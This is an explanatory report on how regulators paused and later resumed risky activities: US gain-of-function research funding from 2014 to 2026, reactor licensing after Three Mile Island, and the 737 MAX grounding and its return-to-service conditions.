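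On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for any project that might "be reasonably anticipated" to make an influenza, SARS or MERS virus cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily among them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause covered all influenza viruses, including seasonal strains.

A month later, the U.S. Government (2014) explained the limits of the pause in a question-and-answer document. It had chosen the three viruses because they threaten human health and spread easily by the respiratory route, so they could cause a pandemic. Scientists could still study natural viruses, unless they expected the tests themselves to make a virus more dangerous. They could also use computer models or isolated genes, as long as they did not produce an infectious virus that could copy itself. Surveillance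 of influenza in the wild could generally continue.

NIH initially identified 18 projects that the pause might affect and asked the scientists in charge of them to judge whether it applied. Herzog and Parson put the number of affected experiments at about two dozen. The Congressional Research Service said the pause affected only a small portion of federal research.

Within this small group, the government immediately halted only the work done under contracts. It asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily, and made the same request of researchers funded by others. NIH also withheld continuation funding, the money that keeps an existing project going, so the pause would eventually affect grant holders too. The head of a funding agency could make an exception by declaring in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

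Unlike the influenza researchers in 2012, officials explicitly promised to evaluate the risks and benefits, and to compare the experiments with safer approaches, before adopting the new policy that would end the pause. But they did not require the risk to fall below a particular level before funding could resume. In principle, they could have concluded that the research was very dangerous and still ended the pause by adopting a policy that severely restricted it. They allowed six months for advice and three months for writing the policy, and hoped to finish in under a year.

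### The dispute over the pause

Researchers disagreed about the pause from the start. Herzog and Parson cite two 2014 editorials in the journal *mBio* as representing opposite sides. In one, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby argued for a moratorium on research intended to create new potential pandemic pathogens. In the other, the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall criticised the pause for its vagueness and its costs.

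The complaint that the pause was vague was partly justified. Researchers had to predict an experiment's outcome to know whether the pause covered it, and experts can reasonably disagree about an experiment that nobody has done. In November 2014, a month into the pause, NIH was still reviewing the 18 projects with the scientists to decide which ones the pause covered. Officials planned to settle unclear cases one at a time.

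Some researchers said the pause endangered routine studies needed for seasonal flu vaccines and slowed the response to an ongoing MERS epidemic. The exception for urgent research was meant for such cases, but scientists had to convince the agency's staff and then get its head's approval. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, recalled colleagues who didn't know whether their laboratory work could continue and who spent a great deal of time justifying it.

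Lipsitch's argument depended largely on how useful the experiments were. He conceded that only dangerous experiments could answer some questions, such as whether a particular natural strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets. But he thought the answers had little value because every strain in nature is different. Inglesby also said that experts seriously disagreed about whether particular projects helped disease surveillance in practice. Both made these points in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, a December 2017 report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

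The two sides therefore disagreed about the benefits of the research as well as the chance of an accident. If safer methods could provide most of the useful knowledge, a long pause would do little harm, and even a small chance of a pandemic would be a strong reason to stop. But a long pause would carry its own risks if public health officials could use the experiments to identify a threatening natural virus before it started to spread. Neither side could show how many lives the research would save, since that depended on future outbreaks and on whether anyone would act on the warnings.

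Herzog and Parson also suggest that even some critics of the research relied too much on quantitative risk assessment. It is hard to quantify the chance that a laboratory will neglect its safety rules, or that someone will deliberately misuse a published result, but these may be among the most important risks.

### Three years of deliberation

The government gave the main advisory work to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal panel that advises on research that could be misused. The board commissioned a 1,000-page risk and benefit assessment and a paper on the ethics of the research. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, held two public symposia so that other researchers could comment. This process was much broader than the one influenza researchers had organised in 2012, and the researchers whose work was in question did not control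 it.

The process was also far slower than officials had planned. The board finalised its recommendations in June 2016, twenty months after the pause began. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued guidance on 9 January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. Government departments still had to use that guidance to develop their own procedures for reviewing the riskiest proposals.

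The pause continued for another eleven months, until the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted its framework on 19 December 2017. HHS stated that this lifted the pause on the research it funded. The pause had lasted three years and two months. Nearly half of that time came after the advisory board had finished its work, so the difficulty of assessing the risks cannot fully explain the delay.

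### What the 2017 framework required

NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) explains which research needed the new review. The framework applied to research expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced" potential pandemic pathogen. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among humans and likely to cause serious illness or death in many of them. It was enhanced if it had become a potential pandemic pathogen because its ability to spread or cause disease had increased. Pathogens found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

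The framework applied to any pathogen that met its definition, not only the three groups of viruses named in the pause. But it covered only experiments likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent, whereas the pause had covered any experiment that might make an influenza virus even slightly more transmissible.

A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review. If the reviewers noticed that it might involve an enhanced pathogen, an official recorded this, but it did not affect the proposal's score. NIH staff then checked all the projects they were considering for funding and sent those within the framework's scope to a multidisciplinary review group at HHS. The group applied eight criteria. Among other things, the research had to be scientifically sound, its benefits had to justify its risks, and the laboratory had to be able to work safely and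 respond quickly to an accident. There also had to be no equally effective but safer way to answer the same question.

Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward" but saw a loophole in that last criterion. If researchers asked a narrow enough question about one strain, a dangerous experiment would always be the only way to answer it with certainty. The criterion could work only if reviewers also considered whether the question was worth answering.

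Inglesby welcomed the department-level review but objected that the framework gave little detail on how to weigh risks against benefits or judge a laboratory's competence. He was also concerned that it exempted surveillance work, and said he would have liked to see it working as intended before the moratorium ended. That would have been a stricter condition than the one the government set in 2014, which required officials to adopt a policy but not to show that it worked.

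Michael Osterholm, a former member of the advisory board, thought that scientists could do the research safely, but worried that the framework did not specify who should be allowed to see the results. Other scientists were relieved that the pause had ended. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the two H5N1 studies, said his group would propose experiments that it had been unable to do during the pause.

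The government assessed the risks, as it had promised. When it lifted the pause, NIH cited the completed deliberations and the new framework as the reasons, not a finding that the risks were small. The government replaced the general pause with reviews of individual proposals, so officials would have to weigh the risks again each time.

### New rules in 2024 and a new pause in 2025

The COVID-19 pandemic reopened the argument, as some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to wild or farmed animals. Critics also objected to US-funded experiments in Wuhan, China, on bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that would require special reviews for more experiments, although it was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's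 *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

The new policy combined oversight of potential pandemic pathogens with oversight of "dual-use" research, whose results could also help someone make a weapon. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller 2024, *New York Times*). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky projects.

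A year later, in May 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order to replace the existing rules with stricter ones and suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. On 7 May, NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency would stop accepting applications for such research and told grant holders to look for it in their current projects. In June, NIH issued a notice on terminating or suspending projects.

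The June notice defined gain-of-function research as work that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more transmissible or better able to cause disease, according to University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). The 2014 pause used a similar test but covered only three groups of viruses. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts thought the order was worded so broadly that it could stop useful, low-risk studies. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

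The projects that NIH suspended suggest that the experts had a point. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that there were 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is a less obvious source of a sudden pandemic than influenza. Some of the suspended projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection with making a pathogen more dangerous.

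### The funding ban of 2026

On 20 July 2026, the US government issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced both the 2024 policy and the 2017 guidance. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) described it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

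| | HHS framework (2017) | Government policy (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Enhanced pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent | Any biological agent, if one of seven kinds of change could seriously harm society |
| Research that meets the definition | Eligible for funding after review | No federal funding |
| Who reviews proposals | A group at HHS | One independent body for all federal agencies |
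| Purpose of the review | To decide whether the benefits justify the risks | To make sure that the project does not meet the definition |

The seven kinds of change include making an agent more harmful or easier to spread, weakening the protection that vaccines or immunity provide, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. Computer modelling is generally still allowed, as it was in 2014.

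Research that could lead to one of the seven outcomes is classed as "potential" dangerous research, and it is still eligible for funding if the review body finds that it does not meet the full definition. Researchers must submit a plan for changing their experiments to avoid a prohibited result. Under the 2017 framework, a laboratory could instead argue that a dangerous result was worth the risk. The new review body is independent of the agency funding the project, but federal agencies set it up and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts.

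Reviewers have some discretion over what the prohibition covers. Research counts as dangerous only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", and a footnote tells reviewers to weigh these against the possible benefits for vaccines and other medical countermeasures. A lenient reviewer could use that footnote to allow much of what the 2017 framework allowed, while a strict one could apply the seven categories to a great deal of ordinary microbiology. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying that the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how officials implemented it.

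The American Society for Microbiology was more critical. It warned that stopping the broadly defined categories of research would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead.

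Like the 2014 pause, the policy works mainly through federal funding, but it puts more pressure on institutions that receive it. Every year, they must report relevant research funded by others, and they can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years over a violation. The government only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, and a working group is considering how to regulate privately funded research.

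The 2025 suspension continued after the policy was issued. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the pause would last until agencies had published detailed guidance and set up the review body. This is a stricter condition than in 2014, because officials have to build at least part of the new system before the pause ends. They were supposed to create the review body within 90 days, by 18 October. The policy gives 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, which would make it due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed the flagged projects as paused and advised institutions to keep checking for guidance.

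## What started and ended the halt in US reactor licensing after Three Mile Island?

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not allow any new reactor to load fuel for eleven months or to run at full power for almost seventeen months. Nearly all the reactors that already had licences kept running.

### The accident and the two-step licence

The accident began on 28 March 1979 in the second of the plant's two reactors, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's history of nuclear regulation, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the core. The control room instruments were confusing, so the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant, and they cut the emergency cooling flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131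 in the reactor, fewer than 20 escaped. Studies of the local population over two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. At the time, though, officials feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, and about 144,000 people left the area.

Safety experts had been preparing for a large pipe break, which they assumed was the most likely way for a core to lose its coolant. The accident at Three Mile Island instead began with a minor mechanical failure, which the operators made much worse. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. So the NRC soon understood what had gone wrong at this reactor, but it had little idea how many other small faults could cause a similar accident.

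At that time, a utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to load its fuel and run it. In 1979 the NRC counted 70 reactors with operating licences and 92 with construction permits. It was reviewing 37 of those 92 for operating licences, and another 28 reactors were waiting for construction permits. The halt affected reactors waiting to start construction or to begin operating, but utilities that already had construction permits could keep building.

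The NRC treated running reactors differently. The day after the accident, the Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power asked it to suspend the licences of all pressurised-water reactors, the type used at Three Mile Island. Harold Denton, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, announced the request in *Petition to Suspend All Operating Licenses for Pressurized Water Reactors*, and it was still pending in November. The NRC instead ordered the owners of these reactors to take specific precautions at once. In August, the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told a congressman that the plants most like the damaged one, those designed by Babcock & Wilcox, had shut down or stayed shut until they had made the first changes (NRC, 1979). The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island was already shut for refuelling when the accident happened, and it did not restart until 1985.

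### How the pause became official

For its first six months, the halt was a de facto moratorium. The NRC replied to a May 1979 letter requesting a moratorium that it would issue no new reactor licences until it had finished evaluating the accident. Hendrie was more guarded in his August letter, writing that "no formal moratorium has been declared", but that the necessary reviews and changes would take at least three months. The staff's first priorities were the damaged reactor and the plants already running.

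On 4 October 1979, the commissioners voted 5–0 that the NRC would issue no new licences without action by the commission itself. The commission's secretary recorded the vote in a memorandum, *Discussion of Procedures for Commission Review of License Applications* (Chilk, 1979). Staff could continue their reviews and present evidence at hearings if they felt ready.

Normally, a licensing board heard contested applications, and the NRC could issue a licence on the board's decision without waiting for appeals. *Affirmation Session 79-36* (Chilk, 1979) records that on 2 November the four commissioners present voted unanimously to suspend that rule "until further notice". A board's approval could now take effect only after two further steps. An appeal board had to consider whether to delay it, normally within sixty days, and the commissioners then had to review the case, which they hoped to do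 within ten days.

The NRC's *Modified Adjudicatory Procedures* (1979), which set out these steps, also warned that a plant might meet every existing regulation and still not qualify for a licence. The commission might change its rules while it studied the accident, or decide in a particular case that they were not enough, so applicants had to meet a standard that had not yet been written.

The new procedure alone would have delayed licences by only a couple of months. The commissioners halted licensing when they announced that they would not use their new power to approve anything for the time being. According to TIME's *Nuclear Freeze*, they expected this to last at least six months and possibly two years. The range was wide because the end of the pause depended on work they had not finished planning.

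The nuclear industry protested at once. In the letter *Nuclear Regulatory Commission November 5th decision on Nuclear Construction Permits*, Mitte (1979), a citizen, accused the NRC of following public opinion instead of facts. The same file contains a statement by Carl Walske, president of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association. He thought it illogical to hold back a few reactors while letting 70 others run on the basis of the same lessons from the accident, especially since some of the 70 were twins of the delayed reactors. He estimated that each delayed reactor cost consumers $2 million a week in interest. He also urged the Forum's members to write to the commissioners, so the letters the NRC received that winter are a poor measure of wider opinion.

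Walske had a point, since a licence does not make a reactor safer than an identical one next door. But shutting down the operating plants would have removed 11.5% of the country's electricity, which would have been hard to replace overnight, while delaying new plants took away no existing supply. It is also easier to alter a reactor before its fuel has become highly radioactive. The NRC had limited staff, and according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), both Congress and people inside the agency wanted the safety of existing reactors to come before new licences.

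### A moratorium that no elected body adopted

President Jimmy Carter had appointed a twelve-member commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the accident. In October 1979 its members considered three proposals for a temporary halt to construction permits. One would have stopped new permits until the investigations were complete and the president and Congress had time to consider the results. It needed seven votes but received six, with four members opposed and two abstaining.

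Kemeny (1979), in *Supplemental Views*, regretted the result. He had voted for the proposal and for a stronger version, which got four votes. Eight of the twelve members supported at least one of the three versions, but they could not agree on the criteria for a halt. According to Walske, however, the commission rejected a moratorium because it feared an open-ended delay. That may have been true of some members, but Kemeny's figures show that most members wanted some kind of pause.

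The commission noted that the NRC could continue licensing plants case by case. Zboyovsky (1979), a company president, therefore wrote to Denton to complain that the freeze went against the commission's advice.

In May 1979 the House Interior Committee voted 23 to 7 for a six-month moratorium on construction permits. The Speaker of the House said he would be very surprised if it did not pass, according to the newspaper report *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants*. In July, however, the Senate rejected a six-month moratorium by 57 to 34, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Power* (1979). In November the full House rejected a similar proposal from Representative Edward Markey by 254 to 135.

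Markey's proposal would have affected eight plants at most. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979) calls the proposal's effect partly symbolic, because the NRC had already stopped issuing permits. Some members may have voted against it for that reason, so the vote does not show that the House wanted licensing to resume.

Carter responded to Kemeny's report on 7 December in *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Carter, 1979). He endorsed the NRC's pause but rejected a "lengthy moratorium" and asked the agency to finish its work within six months. He worried mainly about oil, because the revolution in Iran had just shown how unreliable imports could be, and he estimated that one nuclear plant could replace 35,000 barrels a day. He could only urge the NRC to hurry, because it is an independent agency whose commissioners made the licensing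 decisions. But he could choose its chairman, and he announced that he would replace Hendrie with someone from outside the agency. Commissioner John Ahearne would be in charge until then.

The commissioners had started the pause by their own vote, and only they could end it. They used the same power in 2012, when they stopped issuing licences over the storage of nuclear waste. They lifted that halt two years later (Cama, 2014, *Regulators Lift Nuke Plant Licensing Moratorium*).

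### The Action Plan

The Kemeny Commission, congressional committees and auditors, the industry and the NRC's own staff had all been investigating the accident, and their recommendations overlapped. The NRC merged them into one Action Plan with safety objectives, methods for meeting them and deadlines. In a reply to a member of the public, Denton wrote that he hoped utilities would have the approved requirements shortly after 15 February 1980. He conceded that the delay would noticeably reduce the power supply.

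Many of the reforms concerned people more than machinery. The NRC tightened operator training and testing, promoted the use of simulators and began reviewing control rooms. It decided to station at least two inspectors at every plant. It also set up an office to study reports from operating reactors, to avoid missing another series of warnings, and required plans for evacuating everyone within ten miles of a plant.

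A new reactor could not reasonably wait for all of this, since some of the research would take years. The NRC had to decide which items a plant must complete before it started. In January 1980 the staff had a list of about 50 requirements for new operating licences. NUREG-0694, the NRC report that contains the final version, describes how staff members visited plants to find out whether the list could itself make a reactor less safe. The NRC then dropped some of the items. The worry was sensible, because operators who have to learn many new procedures at once, on equipment that has just changed, may make new mistakes.

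The commissioners approved the shorter list on 7 February. According to the NRC, they considered its requirements "necessary, but not necessarily sufficient" for a new licence. Utilities now knew the minimum they had to do, but the commissioners could still require more. They approved a revised list on 15 May, about three weeks before Carter's deadline.

The condition for ending the halt was therefore a set of requirements. In a later reply to a member of the public, the NRC said it had stopped licensing until it could develop criteria for improved safety. It had not promised to show that the risk of an accident had fallen below a particular figure, and it would have struggled to produce a figure that people trusted. A large study published in 1975 had estimated that nuclear power posed very small risks compared with fires, dam failures and air crashes. Critics said the study had overlooked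 many ways an accident could happen. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident.

### A staged return at Sequoyah, Salem and North Anna

The first reactor to benefit was Sequoyah 1 in Tennessee, owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company. The NRC's staff divided its startup into stages. TVA would first load the fuel and test the reactor at essentially zero power, then test it at up to 5% of full power, and only then begin regular electricity generation. At 5% the reactor would still produce about 170 megawatts of heat, but the core would contain far less of the intensely radioactive material that builds up at full power. If the cooling failed, the operators would have more time to respond and less radioactive material could escape.

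The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent expert panel, had supported low-power operation in December 1979. Its report, *Interim Low Power Operation of Sequoyah Nuclear Power Plant, Unit 1*, found "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at about 5% power without undue risk to the public. The committee had not finished reviewing full-power operation or what the Three Mile Island accident meant for the plant.

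TVA proposed to use this stage for nine special tests. Several concerned natural circulation, in which rising hot water and sinking cool water keep coolant moving through the reactor without pumps. The operators would simulate a sudden shutdown, a loss of outside electricity and a loss of nearly all electrical power, and see whether the reactor still cooled itself. These tests would train the crew and produce data unavailable from an idle reactor, so partially lifting the pause helped supply some of the missing safety evidence.

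On 28 February 1980, Denton recommended licensing Sequoyah that afternoon. According to the transcript of the NRC's *Briefing On Sequoyah Operating License* (1980), his staff had completed their review only for fuel loading and zero-power tests, and still had several issues to settle before tests at 5% power.

The commissioners also examined problems unrelated to Three Mile Island. French engineers had found small cracks beneath the metal lining of some reactor vessels, and Sequoyah's vessel came from a European manufacturer whose methods raised the same concern. TVA inspected all the nozzles where pipes joined the vessel and found cracks up to about five-eighths of an inch long. The staff judged them harmless because they were within the permitted size and would grow by at most four thousandths of an inch in forty years.

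A stuck relief valve had started the disaster at Three Mile Island, yet Sequoyah's draft licence required TVA only to "commit" to a programme for testing relief and safety valves. A staff member explained that the research could take up to a year and a half. Commissioner Peter Bradford asked why the NRC did not simply order TVA to do the tests, and Denton agreed to change the wording. But Sequoyah would still load its fuel before the tests were finished. The NRC was willing to accept some safety evidence later, as long as the licence obliged the utility to produce it.

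By mid-May, the NRC had allowed two more reactors, Salem 2 in New Jersey and North Anna 2 in Virginia, to load fuel and run low-power tests (NRC, 1980). Sequoyah had been the first allowed to run at low power, but in August 1980 North Anna 2 received the first full-power licence since the accident.

The NRC's forecasts show roughly how much the pause reduced licensing. Four months before the accident, the NRC (1978) expected to issue fourteen operating licences over the 1979 and 1980 fiscal years. In June 1979 the NRC (1979) expected nine, none of them before October. By the following April the NRC (1980) expected only three. It also did not expect to complete any construction permit review before October 1981, so the halt in construction permits outlasted the halt in operating licences.

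Reactors were also still waiting for licences after the official pause ended. In 1981 Congress was considering two bills that would have let the NRC issue temporary operating licences before completing public hearings, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1981). Over the nine years after August 1980, the NRC granted full-power licences to more than 40 other reactors.

### Did the accident end reactor building in the United States?

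American utilities continued building reactors after Three Mile Island. Most of the 40 or so reactors licensed after the accident had received their construction permits in the mid-1970s, and their owners went on to finish them.

Orders for new reactors stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Utilities ordered none after 1978, and the NRC received no applications for construction permits after that year, so the accident cannot have caused the earlier decline. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Facilitating the Nuclear Alternative* (1978) reported that demand was already uncertain and falling, and that a new plant took 10 to 12 years to bring into use. The Carter administration had proposed a bill to shorten that time, by as much as half according to its supporters. The Heritage Foundation's 1978 paper on the bill, *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)*,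 reported that forecasts of nuclear growth were already shrinking. Some states had also begun to restrict new plants by then, mainly because the country had nowhere to store nuclear waste permanently (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026).

World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* reports that no company started building a new reactor between 1977 and 2013. It attributes this largely to cheaper electricity from gas and to plant delays in the 1970s and 1980s. The association represents the nuclear industry and has reason to play down safety concerns, but the gap in construction starts began two years before the 1979 accident, which supports its main point.

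Costs had risen enormously, as two plants in New England show.

| | Yankee Rowe, Massachusetts | Seabrook, New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for construction permit | 1956 | 1973 |
| Received operating licence | 1960 | 1990 |
| Capacity | 175 megawatts | 1,150 megawatts |
| Construction cost | About $39 million | Over $6 billion |
| Cost per kilowatt | About $220 | Over $5,200 |

Seabrook cost more than twenty times as much per kilowatt. Consumer prices rose roughly fourfold between 1960 and 1990, so the increase after inflation was about fivefold. These are extreme cases, and Seabrook was one of the most fiercely contested plants in the country. Its owners also spent seventeen years in the licensing process, six of them before the accident.

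The pause itself was cheap compared with $6 billion. At Walske's rate of $2 million a week, a plant that was ready to start but had to wait a full year would have cost its customers about $100 million in extra interest, which was still a serious sum for the utilities waiting for licenses.

The accident did more lasting damage in other ways. One survey found for the first time that more people opposed building new reactors than supported it, although the public did not want to close the existing ones. The NRC also listed twelve planned reactors that utilities had cancelled or withdrawn since September 1979, but it did not give reasons, so the list does not show how many would have survived without the accident. Utilities that already doubted whether they needed a plant now also had to allow for new rules and more determined opponents.

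The new evacuation rule gave opponents a way to block a finished plant, because it relied on state and local governments to help with the planning. New York refused to help for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and Massachusetts refused for Seabrook, which lies close to the state line. The explosion of a Soviet reactor at Chernobyl in 1986 hardened the opposition in Massachusetts. In 1988 the NRC decided that it could consider a utility's own emergency plan if the state would not cooperate, and it licensed Seabrook on that basis. Shoreham had received a construction permit in 1973 and later a low-power licence, but its owner agreed with the state never to operate it.

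Shoreham showed how risky the two-step system had become for investors, who could pay for an entire plant before learning whether it would be allowed to run. By the late 1980s the NRC was working on a one-step alternative, and under its current rules a utility can apply for a single licence to build and operate a plant.

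## What must be shown before a grounded aircraft type flies again?

Aviation regulators usually ground every aircraft of a suspect design, old and new, and let each one fly again once its owner has completed a specified inspection or repair. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the NRC held back new reactors while identical ones kept running.

### How a regulator grounds a whole type

Before a new airliner model can enter service, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's finding that the design meets the safety rules. Each aircraft built to that design then gets its own airworthiness certificate. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for both, although it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf.

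If a dangerous fault appears later, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct it on every aircraft of the type. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year under its safety programme, and only 50 to 100 of them lead to directives, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). A manufacturer can also advise airlines in a service letter, but Flying's *NTSB Focuses on Maintenance Procedures on First Day of UPS Crash Hearing* reports that only a directive is mandatory.

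A directive grounds an aircraft type when it forbids flight until the owner has taken a required action. On 4 November 2025 a UPS cargo plane, an MD-11, lost its left engine during take-off in Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed. Four days later the FAA prohibited MD-11 flights until owners had inspected and repaired their aircraft using a method it had approved. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) records that on 14 November the agency extended the order to the older DC-10 and MD-10, because their engines hang from similar structures. The two orders covered 167 US aircraft. The FAA skipped public consultation and acknowledged that investigators did not yet know why the engine had come off. To issue the orders, it only had to find that the same unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design.

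The FAA has other ways to ground a type. It suspended the DC-10's type certificate in 1979 and issued an emergency order of prohibition against the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

Each country decides which aircraft may use its airspace, but most regulators follow the regulator in the country where the aircraft was designed, because it knows the design best. For American aircraft that meant the FAA, and other regulators had long moved "in lock-step" with it (Lincoln Daily News, *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes*, 2020) but stopped doing so in March 2019.

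### Two crashes of the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handles when its nose is high. US rules require aircraft to be designed so that the pilot must pull harder on the control column as the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) increases. Boeing met this rule with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

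The original MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor wrongly indicated a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again each time the pilots corrected it. This happened on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019. The first crash killed 189 people and the second killed 157, according to NBC News' *FAA clears Boeing 737 Max to fly again* (2020).

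Between the crashes, the FAA left the MAX in service and relied on pilots to deal with the fault. In November 2018 it issued a directive on how to recognise unwanted stabiliser movement and switch off the electric motor causing it. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but at high speed they couldn't turn the stabiliser back by hand.

China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the day after the second crash. Its regulator noted that both aircraft were new and that both had crashed soon after take-off. Indonesia did so the same day. On 12 March, Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, suspended MAX flights too. Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the United States followed a few hours later.

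The FAA was late to ground the MAX because it wanted data connecting the two crashes. On 11 March it told other regulators that the aircraft was still airworthy, and the next day its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency had found no basis for grounding it. On 13 March the FAA received refined satellite tracking data, which showed that the two aircraft had flown similar paths, and physical evidence from the wreckage about how the Ethiopian aircraft was configured just after take-off.

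Waiting for data was harder to defend because the FAA already knew something about the fault. In December 2018 its analysts had estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer as many as 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency judged this risk acceptable for the months Boeing needed to correct the software. Given that estimate, a second crash in similar circumstances was a strong reason to stop flights before studying the connection.

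### The US conditions of November 2020

On 18 November 2020 the FAA lifted its order, ending what The Washington Times (2020) called the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) listed what owners had to do to each aircraft first:

- **Flight control software.** MCAS now compares both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight and the pilots see a warning. It can act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone.
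- **Displays.** New software shows an alert when the two sensors disagree. On the original MAX, this alert had worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator.
- **Wiring.** Mechanics had to separate certain wires that control the stabiliser, since a short circuit between them might move it.
- **Sensor test and readiness flight.** Each aircraft needed a test of its angle-of-attack sensors and then a flight to check that it was ready to return to service.
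- **Procedures.** Airlines had to adopt new emergency checklists and stricter limits on flying with certain equipment out of order.

Pilots also needed special training, including sessions in a full flight simulator. Before the grounding, a pilot qualified on the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course that did not mention MCAS. According to AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020), the FAA had to approve every US MAX operator's revised training programme, so lifting the order did not return any MAX to service that day.

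FAA pilots tested the proposed changes in certification flights in the summer of 2020, and in September airline pilots of varying experience from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried the new procedures. The FAA simplified one checklist after the airline pilots' trials. A separate technical board reviewed the MCAS redesign. Its members came from the US Air Force, NASA, a transport research centre and parts of the FAA that had not worked on the original certification.

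The public submitted about 230 comments. Some commenters, including families of people killed on the Ethiopian flight, objected to keeping MCAS or to a design in which a single failure could disable it. The FAA replied that the MAX could fly and land safely without MCAS, which the aircraft needed only to meet the rule on column force. A system must keep working after any single failure only if the aircraft cannot fly safely without it. In the crashes, MCAS was dangerous because it acted on false information, so switching it off when the sensors disagree removes the main hazard. The FAA's answer depends on the claim that an ordinary crew can handle the aircraft with MCAS off, which it supported with analysis, simulator trials and test flights.

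### How other regulators' conditions differed

In 2019 EASA set four conditions of its own. It had to approve Boeing's design changes itself instead of relying on the FAA, carry out a broader independent review of the aircraft, and be satisfied that the two accidents were sufficiently understood and that pilots were adequately trained.

EASA cleared the MAX on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. The required aircraft modifications were largely the same, but some operating rules differed. The stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, but false sensor readings can also set it off, and it is very distracting if it won't stop. EASA let pilots disable it in that situation, as did Canada, which allowed flights from 20 January. EASA also temporarily banned use of the autopilot for certain high-precision landings and got Boeing to agree to develop another source of angle-of-attack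 data. Brazil had accepted the FAA's conditions within a week of the FAA's decision.

China waited until December 2021 to issue its directive, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. It had asked for approved design changes, fully trained pilots and clear findings about both accidents. Trade disputes with the United States and the fall in travel during the pandemic may also explain part of the delay. But even regulators that broadly trusted one another set different conditions after reviewing the same crash data.

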